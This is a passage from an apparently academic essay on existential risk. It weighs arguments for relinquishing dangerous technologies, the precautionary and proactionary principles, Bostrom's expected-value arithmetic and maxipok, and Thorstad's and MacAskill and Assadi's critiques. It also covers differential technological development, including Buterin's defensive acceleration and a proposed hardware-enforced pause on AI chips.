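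Finally, the critics argued that a ban might make the world more dangerous by delaying protective technologies and weakening those who obeyed it. The point about protection is strong in biology, where research that could produce a new disease may also produce the vaccine. It is weaker for dangers that don't exist yet. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, considers a proposal for police robots to hunt down runaway replicators, and observes that if the robots succeeded, people would be roughly as safe as they were before anyone invented replicators. If a ban worked, nobody would need this defence, so losing protection counts against a ban mainly if the ban is likely to fail, or if the same technology would also protect people from natural dangers.

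More argues that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people and leave power with the irresponsible. Rubin calls this "arms race logic" and grants that nobody can ignore it. The argument is most persuasive when no authority governs the competitors, and it weakens as more of them agree to restraint and can check that the others comply. Acting on it can also make matters worse, because each side's effort to stay ahead speeds up development of the dangerous technology.

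By 2019 Bostrom was recommending restraint in particular fields. He still thought a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising", but he advised against work on biological weapons and on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear bombs easier to build and would at best make nuclear power slightly cheaper. This is close to a narrow version of Joy's proposal. Verdoux, correcting other transhumanists, points out that Joy never opposed technology as such.

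### Precaution and learning by doing

Joy wanted to give up particular fields, whereas the precautionary principle is a general rule for any activity that might do harm. Governments have written versions of it into environmental treaties since the 1980s. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 goes further by covering any threat of harm to health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

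Bostrom's argument resembles the Rio version, since he also wants people to act against irreversible harm before anyone can prove that it will happen. The Wingspread version is open to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection, described in *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013), that precautions create risks of their own. Strict testing protects patients from unsafe drugs but keeps good drugs from people who need them, so the principle seems to forbid the tests it requires. Existential risk raises the same difficulty. If a biological technique might lead to either an engineered plague or a cure for a natural one, using it and banning it both risk catastrophe, and a rule against taking risks doesn't settle which to choose.

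More proposed the opposite rule in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which grew out of a conference his Extropy Institute held in 2004. Under his rule, anyone who wants to restrict a technology must prove the case for it. Known threats take precedence over hypothetical ones, and immediate threats over distant ones. Restrictions are worth considering only where the possible harm is severe and significantly probable. More recommends "learning by acting", and says that if earlier generations had followed the precautionary principle, people would have no X-rays or chlorinated water.

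These rules suit dangers that people can survive and correct, but nobody can learn from an action that kills everyone. Existential risks are also mostly hypothetical and often distant, so the principle tends to rank them low. But More also gives priority to irreversible harm and to the measures with the highest expected value, which can conflict with his other rules. Suppose a known hazard will kill one million people, and an unproven one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion. The unproven hazard's expected death toll is eight million, so it ranks first by expected value but second under More's preference for known threats.

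Holbrook and Briggle argue that the precautionary and proactionary principles both require people to gather some knowledge before they act, and differ only in how much. This is persuasive for activities like gas drilling, where inspectors can test the water afterwards and shut the well, but less so for existential risks, where all the inspection has to come first.

Max More disagrees with Bostrom about values as well as methods. He wrote in 2000 that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for anyone who valued the free pursuit of knowledge and progress. He did not consider "mere survival" enough. Bostrom doesn't either, but he expresses this by counting survival without further development as a kind of catastrophe.

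### Could giving up technology ever be safe?

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom acknowledges that the greatest existential risks now come from technology. He argues that we should not blame technology for them, because "the way we have defined existential risks" makes failing to develop it an existential disaster too. He classes this failure as technological arrest, although he introduced that category for a different case, in which becoming posthuman proves too difficult. He concludes that without technology, the chance of avoiding existential risk would be "nil".

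This is the weakest step in the transhumanist case against relinquishment, because it depends mostly on how existential catastrophe is defined. Suppose humanity can choose between two policies. If it permanently gives up advanced technology, it has a 1% chance of extinction and will otherwise live comfortably at its present level for a very long time. If it continues, it has a 20% chance of extinction and will otherwise reach a good posthuman future. On Bostrom's definition, giving up technology carries a 100% risk of existential catastrophe and continuing carries a 20% risk. Someone who cares only about human survival would compare 1% with 20% and choose to give up technology, even while agreeing on all the facts.

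The two people disagree about how much a comfortable plateau is worth. Let extinction be worth 0, the posthuman future 1 and the plateau *p*. Giving up technology has the higher expected value if

$$0.99\,p > 0.80$$

which means that *p* has to be more than about 0.81. A transhumanist may think that the plateau is worth a thousandth of what humanity could achieve, in which case continuing is clearly better. That is a coherent position, but it depends on the first premise, that the best lives lie beyond present limits and are far better than ours. Calling the plateau an existential catastrophe expresses this belief without giving any further reason for it.

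Another argument, which does not depend on the definition, is that a civilisation without advanced technology could not stop a large asteroid or survive the death of the Sun, so giving up technology makes eventual extinction certain. This is a good reason to develop technology eventually, but not a reason to hurry. If natural hazards had a one in a million chance of killing everyone each year, the chance of extinction over the next 25,000 years would be about 2.5%. That is far below Bostrom's estimate of the risk humanity already faces, most of which he attributes to human activities.

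Verdoux defends the transhumanist programme without assuming that technology makes life better. He accepts that the programme would make humanity more likely to destroy itself, but argues that every alternative would be worse. Banning whole fields would drive the research underground, where amateurs would do it less safely. Allowing new technology but forbidding its use on people would leave the weapons in place. Returning to hunting and gathering would mean mass starvation. But people with enhanced intelligence might manage the dangers better. Verdoux therefore treats enhancement as a means to safety, which reverses the usual order of safety first and enhancement later.

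Verdoux is Torres under another name; in *Rational Capitulationism*, Torres (2009) claims authorship of Verdoux's paper. The paper argues by elimination, so its failure to seriously consider narrow bans or a slower pace weakens its case. Greater intelligence would also help anyone who wanted to build a weapon.

Someone who sees no value in a posthuman future can still accept much of the transhumanist case: that extinction would be terrible, that people can't learn to prevent it by trial and error, and that governments will spend too little on preventing it. They might even be more cautious than Bostrom, because they have less to gain from the technologies that create the danger. But they have no reason to rule out relinquishment in advance, and would judge each ban by whether it would work and what people would lose by it. They might accept a permanent ban on every technology that could make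 people posthuman for the sake of safety, while Bostrom would have to count a successful ban of that kind as an existential catastrophe.

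## From the size of the loss to a rule for action

Someone who sees no value in posthuman life still has to decide how much worse extinction would be than a disaster with a few survivors. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars.

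In a world of eight billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill everyone, 80 million more. Parfit expected most people to say that the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

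### How people answer Parfit's question

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked more than 2,300 people a version of the question. They replaced 99% with 80% to make recovery seem more plausible, and did not say what the catastrophe was. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater. The table shows the percentage who chose the second difference, and so found extinction uniquely bad.

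| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose main cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| It sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
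| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect what comes later. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras than when they were human, and a one-paragraph reminder about the future roughly doubled the share who found human extinction uniquely bad. The sterilisation result is less secure, because in the American sample the difference from the standard version could have been due to chance.

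Neglect can't be the whole explanation, since at least half of the people who read the reminder still thought the first difference was greater. Some of them may hold a person-affecting view, and others may doubt that the future will be especially good. In a separate American sample, people expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse. For the last column, the researchers deliberately recruited people who had already made existential risk their chief concern, so the high figures there don't show that careful thought leads to Parfit's answer.

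Newer surveys suggest that most people don't set priorities by multiplying probabilities and losses. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight public issues. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. In another of the surveys, the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% before prevention became the top priority. In China, the figures were 15% and 40%. A short course in expected value changed neither the threshold nor the priorities. But the wording of the question matters a great deal. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction without mentioning other issues, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority".

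### Bostrom's arithmetic

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom put numbers on the lives that extinction would prevent. His cautious case assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth and that a billion people live there at any one time for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, there are a billion lives in each of ten million centuries:

$$10^9 \times 10^7 = 10^{16}$$

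Suppose someone lowers the risk of losing this future by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives. On a person-affecting view, the same reduction would save an expected 80 of the eight billion people alive today.

His larger case allows for space settlement and for minds that run on computers, which he estimates could bring the total to at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and considers lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

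$$10^{52} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{30}$$

Bostrom writes that this reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That comes to 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because with either figure the slightest effect on existential risk outweighs any ordinary good deed.

This also makes the calculation hard to use, because nobody can detect a change of 10⁻²⁰ in the risk or tell whether a given action would raise or lower it by that much. The figures support looking for actions with a noticeable effect on the risk more than they support choosing between actions with tiny effects.

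### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom offers people who want to do good impartially a rule of thumb, maxipok, so that they don't have to repeat these sums before every decision. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

The name "maxipok" echoes maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Maximin has strange implications for existential risk. No action can reduce the risk to zero, so extinction is the worst case whatever anyone does. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk from 20% to 10% but require people to give up their holidays. The worst case is extinction without holidays if they adopt the programme and extinction with holidays if they don't, so under maximin they should reject it. Bostrom remarks that the rule would have everyone start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Under maxipok,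 people should adopt the programme because it raises the probability of survival.

Maxipok ignores costs and treats every OK outcome as equally good. Bostrom calls it a rule of thumb, partly because he accepts that people have other moral aims.

### Reasons that do not depend on counting future lives

A person can reject the utilitarian sums and still give existential risk a high priority. One reason Bostrom gives is that people may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so they should preserve their ability to find out and to act on what they learn. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

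Suppose the future is worth 100 if one moral theory is true and −80 if another is, and you think the two theories are equally likely. If humanity carries on in either case, the expected value is 10. If humanity will learn which theory is true and stop in time when the future would be bad, the expected value is half of 100 plus half of zero, or 50. The option to stop is therefore worth 40, and extinction now would destroy it along with the future.

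The option is worth less if later generations might not use it well. If they would stop a bad future only half the time, the expected value falls from 50 to 30. A tyranny might learn that it was doing harm and carry on anyway. Option value is therefore a reason to protect people's freedom to change course as well as their survival.

Bostrom also suggests that each generation may have a duty to look after what earlier generations built and pass it on. Ord makes a similar argument in *The Precipice*, drawing on Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. This duty doesn't depend on how many people might live in future, so disputes about that number don't weaken it. For the same reason, it can't be used to show that a tiny reduction in risk is worth more than saving millions of lives. It also gives little reason to regard a comfortable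 plateau as a catastrophe, because people on a plateau could preserve everything they had inherited.

### Surviving more than one century

Bostrom calculates as if the whole future is either lost or kept, but humanity would have to survive ten million centuries for all 10¹⁶ lives to be lived. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses a simple model, which he credits to Ord, to show how much difference this makes.

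Let *v* be the value of a century and *r* the chance that humanity goes extinct in any given century. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Now suppose that an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets the value of this century, *v*, and then faces a future worth *V*, exactly as before. Together these are worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is

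$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The risk *r* cancels out because when the risk is higher, the action removes more danger, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter. Halving this century's risk therefore gains half a century's worth of value whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and removing it completely gains only one century's worth.

An action that reduces risk by a fixed amount is less valuable in a more dangerous world. Lowering the risk by one percentage point gains 0.5*v* when the risk is 2% per century, but only 0.05*v* when it is 20%. In this model, a high risk that lasts therefore weakens the case for more work on existential risk, even though people who call for that work often stress how high the risk is.

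*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's cautious case. If the risk is 20% in every century, the expected number of future lives is about four billion instead of 10¹⁶. Lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ then adds an expected 50 lives (10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2), compared with Bostrom's hundred million. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting the full billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk to about two in a million per century.

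The objection holds only if the recurring risk stays high. The forum post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a risk of one in 100,000 every thousand years, which leaves humanity about a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a billion years. But at that rate humanity would still last about 100 million years on average, so its future can be enormous even if it almost certainly ends before a billion years.

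Thorstad also shows how other dangers reduce the value of tackling any one danger. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. On the highest of their three risk estimates, each year of life saved would cost between 12.5 cents and $5. They assumed that if no such catastrophe occurred, ten billion people would be alive at any time for the next million years. If the total risk is instead 20% per century and the benefit lasts only for this century, Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. By his estimate, the best health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for one, so the programme could still be a sensible use of public money at that price. On the lowest risk estimate, each year of life saved would cost at least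 $60,000.

Population forecasts could lower the stakes further. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that at most 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman. This projection is much less secure than the algebra because it requires birth rates to stay low for many centuries, even as people could see the population shrinking towards extinction.

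More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* at a 20% risk per century. If the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first, the same reduction is worth 4.5*v*. At a 0.2% risk per century, the two figures are 50*v* and about 50,000*v*. If all centuries are worth the same, an action that cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every century forever would gain only five-ninths of *v*.

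### The time of perils

Few people who think the risk is high today expect it to stay high for ever. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If the civilisation survives, the risk falls and stays low.

Suppose that the risk is *r* for the next *N* centuries and much lower after that, and let V_safe be the value of a future that starts at the lower risk. The gain from removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk becomes

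$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{\text{safe}}$$

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than *fv*. The second is the value of the safe future, multiplied by the extra chance of surviving this century and by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. Thorstad calculates the gain from removing a tenth of a 20% risk.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
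|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

The gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and good reason to try to improve those odds. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

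Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall so far. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that if a country with 5% of the world's people cared about everyone equally, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk, whereas the risk may have to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. But how much people care about a danger doesn't determine how far they can reduce it. A modest increase in concern might persuade countries to sign a treaty abolishing a whole class of weapons.

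Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people grow richer, they gain less from buying more and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. He objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although safety is a public good that they tend to neglect.

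Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only about one in 10,000 per century. An engineered disease or a hostile AI might follow people to Mars. The distances between stars would give better protection, but people may not settle other star systems for thousands of years.

Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils. This is a large omission, because AI accounts for most of the risk in estimates like Ord's. If the danger comes mainly from building the first superintelligent machines, humanity may face it only once, and trustworthy machines might then keep other risks low indefinitely. This is the most plausible way to make humanity permanently safe, but the same copying and checking that could make it work might also make a tyranny permanent.

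The time of perils can dominate the calculation even for someone who doubts all of these arguments. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the risk will be 20% per century for two centuries and one in a million per century after that. In that future, removing a tenth of this century's risk would gain about 16,000*v*, so the 1% chance alone contributes 160*v*. To avoid this result, Thorstad would need to be very confident that the risk will never become that low. But the case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority then depends on a small chance of a vast gain, the kind of reasoning many people distrust in Bostrom's original calculations.

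### Futures between worthless and best

Even if lowering existential risk is enormously valuable, improving the futures in which humanity survives might be more valuable still. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, imagine a time when small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian rule and make all of future civilisation 5% worse. If the future without this government would be worth 100, the choice is between

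$$0.99 \times 100 = 99 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 \times 95 = 95$$

Maxipok chooses the world government, although its expected value is lower.

MacAskill and Assadi's longer paper for Forethought, *Beyond Existential Risk*, separates the two effects of an action *x*, compared with a baseline *b* in which people waste the resources they could have used:

$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

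*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The first term measures the change in existential risk, and the second measures the change in how well things go if there is no catastrophe. For the world government, the first term is +1 and the second is −5.

The second term can be large even when the risk is high. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, making every surviving future 5% better is worth as much as raising that chance to 84%. Removing the risk would increase the expected value by a quarter. If surviving futures would otherwise achieve only a tenth of what they could, improving them might in principle increase the expected value tenfold.

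Maxipok would be a reliable guide if the second term were always small. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this requires "Dichotomy", the claim that almost all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do can produce one in between. Bostrom has suggested that this might be roughly true because civilisations that become good enough might all go on to become nearly as good as possible, much as a planet's gravity draws in anything that comes close enough.

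MacAskill and Assadi reply that a permanent dictator might know what was good and not care. Very rich people might run out of selfish uses for their money and spend the rest on their ideals, but they could have mistaken ideals, such as filling the galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

Another defence is that value may have an upper limit. If a world of a hundred billion happy, free people is already nearly as good as any future could be, humanity might come close to the best outcome just by surviving in decent conditions. But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since adding more victims could always make a world of torture worse. Some futures could then range from slightly bad to extremely bad, and making the worst of them less bad would matter a great deal. On this view, human survival might even have a negative expected value, and maxipok would be the wrong rule for a different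 reason.

A third defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use. A future without that use would then be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they don't think it would establish Dichotomy, because different groups may divide the resources. If the people who use them best control 30% of the galaxy, the future has about 30% of its possible value. Helping them get 31% would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

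Forethought therefore proposes working on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Governments might put expiry dates on treaties about the rights of digital minds, or ban countries and companies from claiming resources in space until people have had more time to think about how to share them.

### Does maxipok survive as a rule of thumb?

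Defenders of maxipok can reply that most bad lock-ins already count as existential catastrophes. If a permanent tyranny or a mistaken religion would leave humanity with less than a tenth of the value it could have had, preventing it falls under maxipok. The rule leaves out only smaller lasting losses, such as the 5% in the world government example or an even division of space between good and bad civilisations. How much this matters depends on how common such losses are. If the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, most lasting mistakes would be large enough to count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would cover most of them even if Dichotomy were false.

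The division of space might also matter less than MacAskill and Assadi suggest. If thousands of independent groups settled different regions, their successes and failures would tend to average out, and the overall result would be hard to influence. Surviving until the groups had spread out might then matter most. This argument holds only if the groups don't share mistakes. For example, a law that denied rights to digital minds could spread with all of them if their founders adopted it before leaving Earth.

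MacAskill and Assadi also argue against a stricter rule than Bostrom's. In their precise version of maxipok, whenever the stakes for the long-term future are highest, any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. They suggest "close" might mean achieving about 90% of the greatest possible benefit. A few realistic exceptions would refute that claim, but a rule of thumb with exceptions can still be worth following if people do better with it than they would with another rule.

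Instead of maxipok, Forethought's *Against Maxipok* proposes preventing bad lock-ins and improving the others, which requires agreement about what an improvement is. China and the United States are more likely to agree to avoid human extinction than to agree on which values should govern space. But maxipok can be hard to apply too. A reader of the newsletter version pointed out in a comment that nobody knows whether slowing AI development or pressing ahead with it would reduce the risk more.

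Bostrom's own argument from option value weighs against the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example. People who don't yet know what is valuable have reason to avoid a permanent authoritarian system, even one that makes them slightly safer. They might accept the same government if its powers expired after fifty years and they were confident it would give them up.

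## Influencing the order in which technologies arrive

People who follow maxipok still have to decide what to do about technologies that are both useful and dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom argued that relinquishing a technology will probably fail if it promises large profits and needs no rare materials or big factories, because someone will develop it anyway. But people can affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which one arrives first. He therefore proposed differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

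The idea is much older than the name. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period who tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours. They also taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

The forum post *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes the order in which technologies arrive from their arrival dates. Suppose a weapon is due in 2040 and the defence against it in 2050, and each year without the defence carries a 3% chance of disaster. The total risk is about 26%. Delaying both by ten years keeps the gap the same, so the risk doesn't change. Bringing the defence forward to 2042 cuts the risk to about 6%.

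### Bostrom's three cases

Bostrom wanted defences against self-replicating nanomachines to be ready before many independent powers could build the machines. Because the machines would probably be easier to build than the defences, this would mean controlling access to assemblers until the defences were ready.

Biotechnology looks more promising. Bostrom would speed up work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them. Most of the protective items also help against ordinary diseases, so governments have reasons to pay for them even if nobody makes a biological weapon. He considers a development that helps attackers and defenders equally to be neutral for security. The exception is a development by countries "we identify as responsible", which he considers beneficial if it increases their lead over possible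 enemies, though those enemies would presumably disagree about which countries are responsible.

He also recommended developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and a superintelligent machine could shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that it would make uploading human minds much easier, which might matter if uploading was a better route to superintelligence than AI.

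Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and replicators carry a 2% risk each year until someone builds a defence. The defence takes two years with a superintelligence's help and 20 years without it. Humanity's chance of surviving both technologies is

$$0.9 \times 0.98^{2} \approx 86\% \quad \text{or} \quad 0.9 \times 0.98^{20} \approx 60\%$$

The first figure applies if superintelligence arrives first, and the second if nanotechnology does. The advantage of getting superintelligence first disappears if people have to rush to do so and the rush raises the risk from superintelligence above about 37%.

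AI has since advanced far ahead of molecular nanotechnology, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Superintelligence will probably arrive first, as Bostrom preferred, although nobody arranged it. This removes much of his reason for wanting superintelligence early, because slowing AI by a few years would probably not let nanotechnology overtake it. There is still some reason for speed, since a superintelligence might also help against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that AI is probably the largest step risk, meaning a risk that comes from entering a new condition. Another year of delay might therefore reduce the total risk even if nobody can delay the other technologies. A delay of centuries would be unwise, because they would arrive in the meantime.

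Bostrom's comparison also leaves out the period before superintelligence. A less capable AI might help someone design a dangerous virus or replicator well before any AI could produce a complete defence.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) apply the principle to risks of all sizes and name three kinds of technology that can reduce the danger from other technologies.

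| Kind | How it reduces the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the dangerous technology | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Limits the harm without modifying the technology | A vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power instead of coal |

Solar power is good evidence that people can change when a technology arrives. Sandberg notes that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about 11% of the original. Early support for solar power therefore helped make it cheap enough for ordinary buyers. A vaccine against a virus that nobody has made yet has no such buyers, so governments or charities would have to keep paying for it.

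Safety devices also have to work in practice. The United States began fitting electronic locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but Sandberg writes that the military resented them and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

Sandbrink and colleagues later made more modest claims for the principle. In their 2023 revision, they call it "one lens" for finding policies, which governments should then judge on broader grounds. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), drops the original name.

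### A choice about vaccines for wild animals

Some researchers have proposed transmissible vaccines, engineered viruses that would spread between wild animals and immunise them. Such vaccines might cheaply stop animal diseases from reaching people. A funder could use the three categories to decide whether to support the research.

1. Find the source of the danger. The vaccine is cheap because it spreads by itself, but for the same reason it might reach animals that nobody meant to treat. Methods for making it spread might also help someone build a biological weapon.
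2. Look for a substitute. Sandberg suggests delivering the vaccine without a virus. If a virus is necessary, its offspring should not inherit the engineered changes.
3. Check how much of the benefit remains. A vaccine that doesn't spread has to reach each animal separately. Vaccine in bait eliminated rabies from foxes in much of western Europe, but baiting millions of bats could be much harder.
4. Add defences that would help whatever the funder decides, such as monitoring animal diseases and developing vaccines for people faster. An article in Big Think similarly recommends getting disease surveillance working before tools for engineering pathogens become cheap.
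5. Estimate the cost of waiting. Suppose the transmissible vaccine would prevent a natural pandemic that has a 0.1% chance of starting each year. Waiting five years then adds about 0.5% to the risk. If publishing the methods would add 0.02% a year to the chance of an engineered pandemic, that would also come to about 0.5% after 25 years.

On these invented figures the two risks are equal, but an engineered pandemic might be deadlier, and nobody could withdraw the methods after publication. A cautious funder would pay for the substitutes and the monitoring first. If baiting proved useless for the animals that mattered most, the case for transmissible vaccines would be stronger.

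### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more political version of the principle. P2P Foundation's *Defensive Accelerationism* describes it as a response to the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and to effective accelerationism, a movement that favours unrestricted technological progress. Buterin also wants rapid progress, but would favour technologies that protect people without strengthening a central authority. He calls this "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

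His update *d/acc* (2025) describes a hypothetical outbreak of a dangerous new virus in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and laboratories anywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when their devices warn them and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months. The arithmetic is plausible. If filtering had already reduced the number of people each patient infects from four to two, and these precautions prevented 60% of the remaining infections, each patient would infect only 0.8 others.

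Buterin found especially compelling the objection that superintelligence may be only about six years away, which wouldn't leave time to build all the defences his original essay proposed. On this view, people also have to slow the dangerous technology. His first answer is legal liability for harm, including liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

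If that were not enough, Buterin would support a temporary pause enforced through hardware. Each industrial AI chip would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, which would have to approve all chips or none so that they could not favour particular companies or countries. Three organisations would still be able to shut down most of the world's AI computing, which is awkward for a programme that began with decentralisation. He accepts this only for an emergency in which the danger arrives before the defences.

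### Predicting which technologies will protect people

Inventors and governments have often misjudged what a technology would do. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers later used a translation in designing stealth bombers.

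Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they come from its defining feature. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so physicists could foresee the destructive power of a nuclear bomb before anyone had built one. Research that makes a pathogen more transmissible is another fairly clear case.

People often learn what a technology does only after it has become hard to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends considering knowledge and control separately, which helps explain why some attempts at restraint succeed and others fail.

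Governments successfully banned blinding lasers through a United Nations protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, which they agreed in 1995 and which came into force in 1998. The Red Cross called it the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had prohibited a weapon before using it in battle. Governments could easily see what the weapon would do, and few armies wanted it much. The ban has gaps, since some countries have since developed lasers that dazzle soldiers or blind sensors, but those gaps do not threaten civilisation.

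In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of advanced encryption because it feared that criminals and foreign enemies would use it. The controls failed because anyone could copy the code, and trade over the internet made them very hard to enforce. The government had also judged the technology too narrowly. Encryption now protects bank payments and private messages all over the world, so the controls might have done more harm if they had succeeded.

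*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a reason to avoid slowing science as a whole. In its model, large organisations have the latest capabilities and use them for defence, while small groups that might attack are *T* years behind. If capabilities grow at a rate *g* each year, and *s* and *o* measure how readily science produces safe and offensive capabilities, then

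$$\frac{\text{defence}}{\text{offence}} = \frac{s}{o}(1+g)^T$$

With a lag of 20 years and *s* equal to *o*, the ratio is 1.49 if science advances by 2% a year and 1.22 if it advances by 1%, so slower science shrinks the defenders' lead. AI could shrink it too. If AI gave small groups half of the capabilities they lacked, the ratio of 1.49 would fall to about 1.20.

The model is a poor guide to wars between states, because it assumes that large organisations defend and small ones attack. It is also an argument about the overall speed of science, whereas differential development tries to raise *s* relative to *o*, which improves the ratio at any speed. Slowing the rollout of a single technology can also help. According to *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), it gives people time to learn about the harms and build protection before the technology is so widely used that the harms are harder to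 reduce.

### Who decides, and what rivals do

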